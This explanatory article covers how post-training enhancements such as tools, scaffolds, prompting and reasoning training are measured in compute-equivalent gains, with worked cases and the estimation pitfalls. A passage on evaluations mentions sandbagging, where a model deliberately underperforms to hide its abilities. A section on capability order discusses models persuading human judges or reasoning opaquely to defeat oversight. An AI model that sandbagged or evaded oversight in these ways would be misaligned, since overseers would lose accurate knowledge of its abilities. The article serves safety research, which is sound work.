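# How gains from post-training enhancements differ between AI capabilities, measured in training compute

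## Post-training enhancements and why their gains are counted in compute

A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves a language model's performance after the first and most expensive stage of its training. Examples include connecting the model to a calculator and asking it to work step by step. Most enhancements cost very little compared with the original training, but some raise test scores as much as a far larger training run would. Researchers therefore often express the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the enhancement. This gain differs greatly between capabilities, and the differences are relevant to which capabilities future models will acquire first.

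### Pre-training and the scaling curve

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers build one in stages. During pre-training, they run enormous amounts of text through the network, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the network's predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of information but does little more than continue whatever text a user gives it.

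Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) in the training run, is the usual measure of the work that went into a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put it at about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, two to produce a prediction and roughly four to work out how the parameters should change. By this rule, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. When developers keep these figures private, outsiders have to estimate the compute. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.8 × 10²⁵ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. Any result that depends on GPT-4's compute is therefore uncertain by at least a factor of two in either direction.

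Operations are worth counting because they predict performance. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured each one's loss, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. Loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, and the pattern held across eight orders of magnitude. Tenfold compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent treatment of deep-learning theory, writes the law as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where L∞ is the loss that remains however much compute is used and α is the small exponent. In both versions, going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP brings about the same proportional improvement as going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, but takes ten times as much compute.

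In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to train larger models, with only modest increases in data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found, in experiments with more than 400 models, that model size and training text should instead grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla, the model trained to test this, used the same compute as the earlier model Gopher but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times the training data. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. This correction matters for what follows because "the compute needed to reach a given score" has a definite meaning only if the developer used the compute well.

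Loss also doesn't directly measure what most people want to know about a model. The scaling curve for a task plots score against training compute for models without the enhancement under study, and its slope gives the returns to scale. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* contains two such curves. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP score little better than chance, and beyond that point accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of high-school competition problems, accuracy rises by about 17 points per tenfold increase, though the trend is much noisier.

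### What happens to a model afterwards

After pre-training, developers fine-tune the base model by training it further on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They then build the model into a product with other software, and users keep finding better ways to get results from it.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) sorts post-training enhancements into five kinds. Tool enhancements teach a model to use external tools, such as a calculator when a user asks for 17% of a restaurant bill. Prompting enhancements change only the input text, for example by placing two solved exercises before a new one so that the model follows their pattern. Scaffolding is a program around the model that gives it memory and runs it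 in a loop. AutoGPT, released in 2023, had GPT-4 break a goal into sub-tasks, store the list, and carry them out one by one.

The remaining two kinds are solution choice and data enhancements. Solution choice means generating many answers to one problem and then picking among them, for example by submitting the most common one. Data enhancements improve the examples used for fine-tuning. For instance, standard cleaning procedures often strip the symbols out of scientific papers, and a model trained on papers with the formulas intact learns to write mathematics properly. The five kinds overlap. Scaffolds commonly generate several candidate solutions, and an agent (a model that acts over many steps toward a goal) usually combines prompting, tools and memory.

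Enhancements use compute in two ways. Fine-tuning uses it once, typically less than 1% of what the original training took. Other techniques need no compute in advance but raise inference compute, which is the compute used each time the model runs. For example, seventy attempts at one math problem use seventy times as much as a single attempt. Davidson and colleagues point out that either expense is small compared with the tens of millions of dollars spent on GPT-4's pre-training, so many more people can enhance a frontier model than can train one.

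Reasoning training came later and fits the five kinds awkwardly because it combines a training technique with extra inference compute, and the two are hard to separate. OpenAI introduced it publicly in September 2024 with o1, a model that works through a long chain of written steps before it answers. Users could already prompt a model to do this, but developers train reasoning models to do it. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* describes o1's training as fine-tuning on written-out reasoning followed by reinforcement learning. The reward works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

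All these kinds of enhancement have become more important over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models and more data. For example, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up the post-training of a smaller model.

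The same techniques are also used to measure what a model can do. To find out whether a model could help a criminal break into a computer network, evaluators first have to draw that ability out, which is called elicitation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target at the capabilities a motivated bad actor could probably reach with a comparable amount of enhancement. It also concedes that elicitation has no clear stopping point, because there is always another way to raise the score.

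The effort testers put into eliciting a model's abilities can affect results more than the choice of model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, argues that a capability claim describes only a test configuration if it doesn't report how the abilities were elicited. It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which changing the elicitation affected results on certain agent tasks much more than changing the model version. Heavy fine-tuning can also mislead, because it may teach a model abilities it did not have, as *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) observes. Light elicitation may miss abilities that a model hides by sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

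### A common unit

Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare enhancements, but the enhancements improved scores on different tests. A mathematics test is scored by the share of problems a model solves. A persuasion experiment typically measures how far readers' agreement with a claim moves along a scale, and even an excellent argument isn't expected to move most readers from one end to the other. A ten-point gain on the first therefore can't be compared directly with a ten-point gain on the second.

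Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare even when the benchmarks share a unit. GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 are both scored by the percentage of correct answers, but on Epoch AI's slopes a ten-point gain corresponds to roughly seven times as much training compute on GPQA Diamond (10^(10/12)) and roughly four times as much on MATH Level 5 (10^(10/17)).

Davidson and colleagues proposed converting every improvement into the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. Compute is a sensible unit because researchers had already established how strongly it affects performance on many kinds of task. The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement on a given task is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply a model's training compute to reach the same score without the enhancement. Suppose that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP solves 30% of a set of problems,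 and 45% once its developer adds a calculator. If a similar model with no calculator needs 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to solve 45%, the gain is 5. An enhancement that does not help has a gain of 1. Calculating the gain from real test results requires a fitted scaling curve and several assumptions, some of them shaky.

Researchers also use compute to measure improvements in training itself. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with a method twice as efficient counts as 2 × 10²⁵. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares training algorithms by their compute-equivalent gain and lets the gain vary with the size of the run. Measuring enhancements in compute also suits regulators who already use training compute as a rough signal of which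 models need scrutiny. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests that they could add a safety buffer, stated in equivalent pre-training compute, to allow for enhancements that nobody has invented yet.

Davidson and colleagues state that an enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on one benchmark is not necessarily as useful overall as five times more training compute. More pre-training tends to improve a model at nearly everything, whereas a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic.

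### The order in which capabilities arrive

Post-training enhancements can change the order in which capabilities appear as training compute grows, if they improve some capabilities more than others. Without enhancements, the scaling curves alone would determine the order. Suppose that models without enhancements can talk a careful reader into a false belief at 10²⁶ FLOP and run a software project unaided at 10²⁷. An enhancement equivalent to ten times more training compute for software, but with no effect on persuasion, would lower the software threshold to 10²⁶, so the two capabilities would arrive together. If the enhancement were equivalent to a hundred times more compute for software, that capability would arrive first, at 10²⁵. A tenfold gain in both would lower both thresholds and leave the gap between them unchanged.

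A capability that needs training compute T without an enhancement needs T/g with the enhancement, where g is the compute-equivalent gain at that level of performance. The ratio between the compute needs of two capabilities then changes from T₁/T₂ to (T₁/T₂) × (g₂/g₁). The enhancement's effect on their order therefore depends on the relative size of the gains. Whether unequal gains widen or narrow the gap depends on which capability needed less compute without the enhancement.

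Gains as unequal as those in the example seem to occur. Epoch AI estimated a gain of around tenfold for early reasoning models on tests of mathematics and science, while OpenAI reportedly found that the first of them barely improved on its predecessor at personal writing and editing. How much such differences can reorder capabilities is less clear. *Training Compute Thresholds* calls it unlikely that enhancements would let a model skip several generations of scaling. If that is right, enhancements can only reorder capabilities that were already fairly close together.

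The order matters to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, because different alignment methods depend on different capabilities staying below some threshold. A method that relies on people judging a model's answers works only while the model cannot persuade the judges to accept bad ones. Reading a model's written reasoning is a useful check only while the model cannot do the dangerous part of that reasoning without writing it down. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* classes this ability among "opaque capabilities". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) sorts influential alignment techniques into four families and examines whether they would fail independently or together. Unequal gains could push several capabilities over their thresholds at about the same training compute, in which case several methods could stop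 working within a single generation of models. If the gains instead spread these crossings out, researchers might see one method fail while they could still rely on the others.

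## How an improvement is converted into training compute

To calculate a compute-equivalent gain, Davidson and colleagues first record the training compute C of a model without the enhancement and its score p on some test. They then record p\*, the same model's score with the enhancement, and estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would also score p\*. The gain is the ratio C′/C.

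Anyone with access to the model can do the first two steps by running the test twice. Estimating C′ is harder, because the plain model that would score p\* usually doesn't exist, and training one would take far more compute than the original run. Davidson and colleagues inferred C′ from scores that other researchers had published for models of a few different sizes, and ran no experiments themselves. For some enhancements C′ doesn't exist, because no plain model of any size could attempt the task.

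### Finding the plain model that would match

The simplest method gives only a lower bound on the gain. If a small model with an enhancement outscores a larger model without it, and scores rise with compute, then a plain model would need even more compute than the larger one to match the small model. The gain therefore exceeds the ratio of the two models' training compute. For example, a plain version of AlphaCode, a 2022 system that writes programs for competition problems, had 1.1 billion parameters, was trained on 590 billion tokens, and solved 6.7% of the problems. A version with several enhancements had 284 million parameters, was trained on 354 billion tokens, and solved 7.5%. Calculated as parameters times tokens, the larger model's training compute was about 6.5 times the smaller's, so the enhancements together had a gain of more than 6.

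Such a bound can't exceed the range of models tested. If the largest plain model took 20 times as much training compute as the enhanced one, the result is "more than 20" whether the true gain is 21 or 2,000. When several pairs of models on a benchmark yield a bound, Davidson and colleagues normally keep the highest, so the published figure comes from the model size where the enhancement appeared to help most. When there are several plain baselines to choose from, they take the strongest, which tends to lower the figure. If the small enhanced model falls slightly short of the larger plain one, they use the ratio of their training compute as a rough point estimate.

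With scores for at least three sizes of plain model, they can fit a curve instead. Where scores rise steadily with each tenfold increase in compute, as they do on GPQA Diamond above 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

score = a + s × log₁₀(compute)

Here a is a constant and s is the slope, in points per tenfold compute. The plain model has p = a + s × log₁₀(C). The hypothetical matching model has p\* = a + s × log₁₀(C′). Subtracting one from the other removes a and leaves the improvement in points, d:

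d = p\* − p = s × log₁₀(C′/C)

Dividing by s and undoing the logarithm gives the working formula:

CEG = C′/C = 10^(d/s)

Researchers often estimate s from only two plain models, one trained with R times the compute of the other and scoring D points higher. Then s = D/log₁₀(R), and the formula becomes CEG = R^(d/D). The formula works in any units as long as d and s share them, so it also applies to persuasion experiments that measure shifts in opinion.

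Epoch AI estimated gains for reasoning models by fitting a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, to the scores of a single model family, because a straight line would eventually pass 100%. It found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score and divided that by the compute of the plain model. If the sigmoid runs from 0 to 100%, the log-odds, ln(P/(1−P)), rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, where P is the share of correct answers. The gain is then 10^(Δ/k), where Δ is the rise in log-odds from the plain model to the reasoning model and k is the rise per tenfold increase in compute.

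The choice between a line and a sigmoid affects the result much more near the top of the score range than in the middle. Suppose k is 1, which corresponds to about 25 points per tenfold increase in compute around a score of 50%. Going from 50% to 60% is then equivalent to about 2.5 times the training compute on either curve. Going from 85% to 95% is still equivalent to 2.5 times on the line, but to about 16 times on the sigmoid. Fitting a sigmoid requires enough plain models to determine its shape, and Epoch AI had too few to fit one for the Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok families.

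### Two worked cases

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compares two ways to train a reward model that chooses among many candidate solutions to a mathematics problem. Outcome supervision trains it on whether each solution's final answer is right, while process supervision trains it on a judgement of every step. Most of the direct comparison used small models pre-trained with roughly 200 times less compute than GPT-4. At that size, choosing the best of 500 solutions with the process-supervised reward model solved about 8 percentage points more problems than with the outcome-supervised one.

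To convert the 8-point gain from process supervision into training compute, Davidson and colleagues compared outcome-supervised models at the two sizes. The small model solved about 52% of the problems and the one built on GPT-4 solved about 72%, so 200 times the compute added 20 points. The gain from process supervision is therefore equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the training compute. Using s, which is 8.7 points per tenfold increase in compute, 10^(8/8.7) gives the same result.

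Lightman and colleagues trained their small outcome-supervised models in two ways, one with labels from an automatic check of the final answer and one with labels from their large process-supervised model. They thought the second was the more relevant baseline but left readers to decide. The calculation uses this baseline, which was also the stronger of the two. The line is based on two sizes of model, although the procedure requires three. At GPT-4's size, the process-supervised model solved 78% of problems and the outcome-supervised model solved 72%. The same line converts this six-point difference into a gain of about 5, though the training sets of the two large reward models differed too much for a clean comparison.

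The other case is Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), a scaffold that has a model try many sequences of actions, score the partial results, and return to the most promising ones. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested it with GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. GPT-3.5 answered 32% of the questions correctly with ReAct, a simpler method that alternates between written reasoning and searches, and 71% with the best version of LATS, so d is 39 points.

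Davidson and colleagues lacked a test of a larger plain model on HotpotQA, so they took the slope from *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023). *FireAct* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 500 HotpotQA questions, and with plain question-and-answer prompts GPT-4 scored about 15 points higher. Estimates of the two models' training compute differ by a factor of about ten, so s is 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the 39-point gain is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400. The slope is based on only two data points, and Davidson and colleagues call the result very uncertain.

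A closer look at the slope shows how uncertain. Chen and colleagues tested both models with three kinds of prompt, and each yields a different s:

| Prompt given to both models | GPT-3.5 score | GPT-4 score | s | Gain implied by 39 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 22.4 | 37.2 | 14.8 | about 430 |
| Chain of thought | 28.0 | 45.0 | 17.0 | about 200 |
| ReAct | 31.4 | 42.0 | 10.6 | about 4,800 |

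The last row is probably the best choice, because the 32% that LATS improved on is a ReAct score. Using that row would have made the gain twelve times larger. The ratio of GPT-4's training compute to GPT-3.5's, R, is also a guess, because OpenAI has published neither model's compute. With a 15-point gap between the models, the gain is R^(39/15), or R^2.6. That is about 66 if R is 5 and about 2,400 if R is 20.

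The two studies also disagree on the plain model's score. Zhou and colleagues report 32% for GPT-3.5 without a scaffold on 100 questions, while Chen and colleagues report 22.4% on 500. The gap presumably comes from different questions and prompts, and it is two-thirds as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that sets the slope. Even at face value, a gain of 400 means matching a plain model trained with about 40 times GPT-4's compute, far outside the range between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

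### Large improvements and flat curves

The formula divides d by s, so a gain can be large because the enhancement raises the score a lot or because extra compute raises it very little. If an enhancement adds 10 points on each of two tests, its gain depends on how much plain models improve with compute on each test. Where they gain 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, the enhancement is equivalent to 10 times as much compute. Where they gain only 2.5 points, it is equivalent to 10⁴, or 10,000, times as much.

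The gain of 10,000 in this example is correct if the slope really is 2.5, because a developer would then need 10,000 times more compute to get those 10 points from pre-training alone. But the number mostly reflects how little the test score rises with compute, so it isn't evidence of an unusually powerful enhancement.

Errors in s also affect the gain more on flat curves, because s is in the exponent. If the measured slope is off by up to 20% in either direction, s on the steep test is between 8 and 12 and the gain is between about 7 and 18, which is still a useful estimate. On the flat test, s is between 2 and 3 and the gain is between about 2,200 and 100,000. Flat slopes are also harder to measure to within 20%, since a half-point difference between two models can easily be due to chance in which questions the test includes.

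As s approaches zero the gain grows without limit, and when s is negative the formula stops making sense. Davidson and colleagues ran into both problems. For Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model fine-tuned on scientific text, their straight-line fit put the combined gain from fine-tuning and majority voting at 1,200,000 on the MATH benchmark. They describe some of these Minerva figures as implausibly high and suspect that the straight line doesn't fit the real curve. Even for the smallest PaLM model, with 8 billion parameters, that gain would be equivalent to a plain training run of about 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 2,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI notes that very large gains may refer to a purely fictional run, because not enough text exists to pre-train a model at that scale.

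The negative slope appeared when Davidson and colleagues used a family of Anthropic models to estimate the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. On Aqua, a set of mathematical questions, the model with 175 billion parameters scored lower than the one with 52 billion. The formula divided a positive improvement by this negative slope and returned a gain of 0.05, which would mean that the prompt was equivalent to cutting training compute by 95%. The prompt actually raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points, and Davidson and colleagues call the 0.05 meaningless.

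### Gains that change with scale

A single number for an enhancement's gain is accurate across model sizes only if the scaling curves with and without the enhancement are parallel, and often they aren't. Chain-of-thought prompting typically helps larger models more, and Davidson and colleagues note that small versions of Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator, learned to use them poorly. They therefore report each gain at the scale of the original experiments and avoid applying it to larger models.

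The gain from a better training algorithm can depend heavily on the amount of training compute at which it is measured. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. From its results, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports a gain of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP would give a gain of more than 20,000, but none of the experiments went beyond about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found that three improvements that work at any size had a combined gain of about 3.5 on a model with 165 million parameters, while others help little or even hurt until models are much larger. Josephson did not test post-training techniques, whose gains might vary with size differently.

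When the curves aren't parallel, the gain also depends on which of two legitimate definitions is used. The one used so far is the extra compute a plain model would need to match the enhanced model. The other is the compute an enhanced model can save while still matching the plain one. Suppose a plain model scores 30% at 10²⁵ FLOP and gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, while the enhanced version scores 40% at 10²⁵ FLOP and gains 15 points per tenfold increase. A plain model would need 10²⁶ FLOP to reach 40%, so the gain is a factor of 10 under the first definition. An enhanced model would need about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 30%, so the gain is only a factor of about 4.6 under the second.

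The extra compute needed to match is the 10 points divided by the slope of the plain curve, and the compute saved is the same 10 points divided by the slope of the enhanced curve. If the enhancement works better on larger models, the enhanced curve is steeper, so the compute saved is the smaller of the two. Davidson and colleagues consider the definitions equally valid and use the extra compute needed to match.

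Other researchers use one version or the other. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses Epoch AI's definition, which is how much a model would have to be scaled up to perform as well without the innovation. Josephson explains a gain of 2 as reaching the same loss with half the compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has used to reach a given level of capability, and finds a different rate of progress at each level.

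The difference between compute saved and the extra compute needed to match affects forecasts of which capabilities arrive first. To predict when an enhanced model will cross a capability threshold, a forecaster needs the compute saved, which is how much less training compute the enhanced model needs to get there. Most published gains are estimates of how much extra training compute an unenhanced model would need to match the enhanced one. If an enhancement works better on larger models, a forecast that uses the published figure will predict the capability too early, even if every measurement behind the figure is perfect.

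### The models behind the curve

The slope s should come from plain models that all used their compute well, but most models available in 2023 had not. Google trained all three sizes of PaLM on the same 780 billion tokens, and OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion. By the Chinchilla rule, the largest models in each family had too little text for their size. They scored lower than they could have with the same compute, which makes the curve look too flat and the gain too large. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their PaLM-based estimates for chain-of-thought prompting are too high for this reason.

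In the second estimate, which used Anthropic models, the gain from chain-of-thought prompting was between 1.2 and 2 on seven datasets besides Aqua, whereas several PaLM results had been 9 or more. The Anthropic models' better training probably explains part of the drop. But most of the new datasets involved less mathematics, where step-by-step reasoning helps most, so the two effects are hard to separate. The new estimates also used only two model sizes.

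Slopes can also be too steep. When developers release a series of models over several years, the later ones have better algorithms and data as well as more compute. Fitting a curve to the series attributes the whole improvement to compute, which makes s too large and the gain too small. Epoch AI warns that its own estimates for reasoning models may be too low for this reason.

Comparisons between models from different developers can also mislead. *ReAct* (2022) reports HotpotQA scores for two unrelated models given the same kind of prompt, 30.8% for GPT-3 and 29.4% for the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, PaLM took about eight times as much training compute as the original GPT-3. A slope fitted to these two scores would be slightly negative, so it could not meaningfully convert the gain from LATS into training compute. *ReAct* suggests that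 GPT-3 did better because OpenAI had fine-tuned it to follow instructions, which is itself a post-training enhancement. The models used to fit the slope need to be equally free of such enhancements.

### The choice of tests

Researchers who introduce an enhancement have reason to test it where it does well. Davidson and colleagues also point out that researchers are more likely to include a larger, unenhanced model in their comparison when the enhanced model beats it, and nobody can calculate a gain without that comparison. The highest published gains may therefore come disproportionately from tests on which extra compute does little.

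The LATS result depends heavily on the test. On HotpotQA, the testing environment told the agent whether each answer was right, and the agent could make up to 50 attempts. Users with real questions seldom have such feedback. Zhou and colleagues reasonably chose this set-up to match earlier work and to study how well agents use good feedback, but the result doesn't measure how well GPT-3.5 with LATS would answer unfamiliar questions. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description, LATS raised the share of fully successful purchases from 28% to 38%. That improvement was not converted into a compute-equivalent gain because no comparable slope exists for WebShop.

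The improvement varies even within mathematics. Lightman and colleagues also tested their large reward models on recent exam questions that GPT-4 could not have seen in training. Process supervision beat outcome supervision by 17.8 points in AP Calculus, an American school exam, and by 4.1 points in the AMC, a harder mathematics competition. Nobody has measured how scores on these exams rise with training compute. If both rose by 8.7 points for each tenfold increase, as on MATH, the improvements would be equivalent to about 110 times as much training compute in AP Calculus and 3 times as much in the AMC.

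Chance accounts for some of that spread. The calculus exam had 45 questions, so a score of around 80% has a standard error of about 6 points. With a slope of 8.7, an error of 6 points changes the gain by a factor of 5. Small tests are common in this literature, partly because agents are expensive to run, and they make d as unreliable as s.

### Compute spent at the time of use

The gain is measured only in training compute, so two enhancements that improve the score equally get the same figure, even if one makes the model a hundred times more expensive to run and the other adds no cost. Davidson and colleagues list inference costs in a separate column, and found that enhancements with larger gains tended to have higher fine-tuning or inference costs.

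With LATS, a successful search on HotpotQA used about 173,000 tokens on average. Some of the improvement over a single ReAct attempt comes from trying more often. When Zhou and colleagues let ReAct make 50 attempts and kept the best, its score rose from 32% to 38%. Measured from 38%, LATS adds 33 points instead of 39, and with s at 15 its gain falls from about 400 to about 160. AlphaCode allows a more direct comparison with training compute. With 1 million candidate programs per problem instead of 1,000, its 300-million-parameter version outscored a version trained with about 100 times as much compute. The gain is therefore more than 100, but it requires 1,000 times as much compute on every problem.

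Process supervision doesn't have this problem, because both reward models choose among the same number of solutions. Reasoning models do, since Epoch AI found that extended thinking made one of Anthropic's Claude models write 10 to 20 times more tokens.

Whether leaving out inference compute matters depends on how often people use the model. Suppose that a model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a plain answer takes 10¹³ FLOP, and an enhancement with a gain of 10 makes each answer take 100 times as much compute. The enhancement saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, but the extra compute for answers cancels that saving after about 9 billion answers. A company with hundreds of millions of customers could reach that number quickly, but a criminal who needs the model to do one dangerous thing never would. Leaving out inference compute is therefore usually reasonable when the question is whether a model has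 a capability at all.

### Whether the errors average out

Davidson and colleagues concede most of these problems and say that they lack high confidence in any single estimate. They argue that many uncertain estimates can still be informative in aggregate. Together, their estimates indicate to them that post-training enhancements can cheaply provide improvements that would otherwise need ten or a hundred times more pre-training compute. They add that further experiments could identify the worst cases, such as tests with flat curves, so that researchers can correct or exclude them.

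The defence is fairly good for a claim about the typical enhancement. Suppose that each of the 13 estimates is typically wrong by a factor of 5 in either direction and that the errors are independent. The average of the estimates on a logarithmic scale would then be wrong by a factor of only about 1.6. An average gain of 20 would probably mean a true average between 13 and 31, which is still far more than enhancements cost to develop.

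Comparing domains is much harder because each has only some of the estimates. With two estimates for coding and two for science, each typically wrong by a factor of 5, the ratio between the two averages would typically be wrong by a factor of 5 as well, so a fivefold difference between the domains could easily be noise. More estimates would help, but each requires a published experiment with several sizes of plain model, and such experiments are scarce outside the popular benchmarks.

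More estimates wouldn't remove errors that have a common cause. Undertrained models make s too low, and because s is in the exponent, the error grows with the gain. It therefore doesn't cancel when one domain's gain is divided by another's, as it would if every estimate were too high by the same factor. If the true gains in two domains are 10 and 100 and both measured slopes are 30% too low, the measured gains are about 27 and 720, and a tenfold difference between the domains becomes a 27-fold one.

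The other assumption, that errors are unrelated to the domain, is also doubtful, because flat curves are concentrated in particular subjects at particular times. In 2022, for example, models without enhancements improved slowly on hard mathematics as training compute grew, so the estimated gains there were enormous. The same enhancement had modest gains on broader science tests, where more compute was already raising scores. Averaging over more mathematics benchmarks from that year would shrink the error bars but leave this pattern in place.

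Comparisons are safest when one study tests the same enhancement on several tasks with the same models, because problems with the model family then affect every task. Even then, the gain on one task can be inflated if plain models barely improve with compute on it. Davidson and colleagues recommend going further by running controlled experiments on a single compute-optimal model family, with benchmarks chosen in advance. When the gains for two domains come from separate papers, a two- or threefold difference is too small to distinguish from error, but a hundredfold difference is worth taking seriously if plain models clearly improved with compute on both tests.

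## What the first survey found, task by task

Davidson and colleagues based their 2023 survey entirely on other researchers' results for techniques introduced between 2020 and 2023. Most of those results come from models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, which are now far behind the frontier, so the estimates are best read as historical. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* still used the same measure in 2025.

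Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning took little compute, less than 0.01% of the original training compute for some techniques. Some techniques added no compute to producing an answer, while others multiplied it by a hundred or more. In a shorter summary, Davidson and colleagues put the typical gain between 5 and 30 "for relevant benchmarks". That qualification matters because the headline figure for a technique usually comes from the tests on which it helped most. The table compares those tests with the ones on which the same technique helped least.

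| Enhancement | Largest gains | Smallest gains |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (fine-tuning to use tools) | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | over 7 on question answering; none on questions that need translation |
| Retrieval (looking up similar text) | 43 on Wikitext103; 17 on C4 | almost none on Curation Corpus and LAMBADA |
| Few-shot prompting (solved examples in the prompt) | over 26 on SuperGLUE | about 2 on PhysicalQA and CoQA |
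| Chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM models | over 67 on letter concatenation | below 9 on several mathematics and common-sense tests |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, Anthropic models | 2 on HellaSwag | 1.2 on MMLU; no meaningful figure on Aqua |
| Minerva (fine-tuning on scientific text) | 1,700 on MATH; 67 on OCWCourses | 5 on GSM8K and on MMLU-STEM |
| Minerva with majority voting | 1,200,000 on MATH; 2,400 on OCWCourses | 6 on GSM8K; 12 on MMLU-STEM |
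| InstructGPT (fine-tuning on human feedback) | over 3,900 on rated instruction following; over 130 on three language benchmarks | little or none on many language benchmarks |

The gains were probably even more uneven than this table shows, because Davidson and colleagues reported only the tasks in each paper that they thought most representative of the real gains.

### Tools, retrieval and solved examples

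Toolformer is GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned to call a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. Davidson and colleagues compared it with two larger models that had no tools, OPT and GPT-3, which took about 7 and about 20 times as much training compute. *Toolformer* (2023) reports that the model solved between 29% and 44% of the problems in three sets of arithmetic questions, while GPT-3 solved between 10% and 20%. Toolformer also beat GPT-3 at completing factual statements. On ordinary question answering it beat OPT but lost to GPT-3, so the gain there was equivalent to between 7 and 20 times the training compute, if the three models are otherwise comparable.

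Part of the difference between the gains on factual statements and on question answering comes from how the experiment was set up. Toolformer sent 98% of the factual statements to its question-answering tool, which is itself a language model. That tool had been trained on one of the three question-answering tests, so the researchers switched it off for all three. This left Toolformer with a simple search engine, and it could not reword a failed query or browse the results. With the tool left on, the gain on question answering would presumably have been much larger.

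The gain on dates is a special case because a plain model can't learn today's date from old text, so no amount of extra training compute could match a calendar. On a test with questions such as which day of the week it was 30 days ago, Toolformer answered 27% correctly, plain GPT-J 4% and GPT-3 less than 1%. The estimate of "over 20" is correct here, but "over" any other number would be correct too.

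For translation, the researchers gave the model a passage in English and a question about it in one of six other languages. Toolformer beat plain GPT-J in three of the languages and did worse in the other three. It scored higher in every language with its tools than without them, so the translator helped, but the fine-tuning had made the model worse at some languages. GPT-3 often failed to answer in English and scored below Toolformer in five of the six languages. Applying the rule for lower bounds mechanically would therefore have given a gain of more than 20 here too. Davidson and colleagues sensibly recorded no significant improvement, because plain GPT-J did about as well as Toolformer.

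Retrieval has a model search a large text database for passages similar to the one it is working on. The survey's version is added to a finished model with a little extra fine-tuning, and the tests mostly measure how well the model predicts the next word. On Wikitext103, a model with 172 million parameters and retrieval beat a plain one with 7.5 billion, which gives the gain of 43. These were the smallest enhanced model and the largest plain one, so the experiment could not have produced a higher figure.

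Lifland, Becker and Campos re-tabulated the survey's estimates by data set in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment. They note that the training corpus contained text very similar to the text that produced the gain of 43. Retrieval is most useful when the database holds something close to the answer. They put the gain from retrieval at about 2 on an average task.

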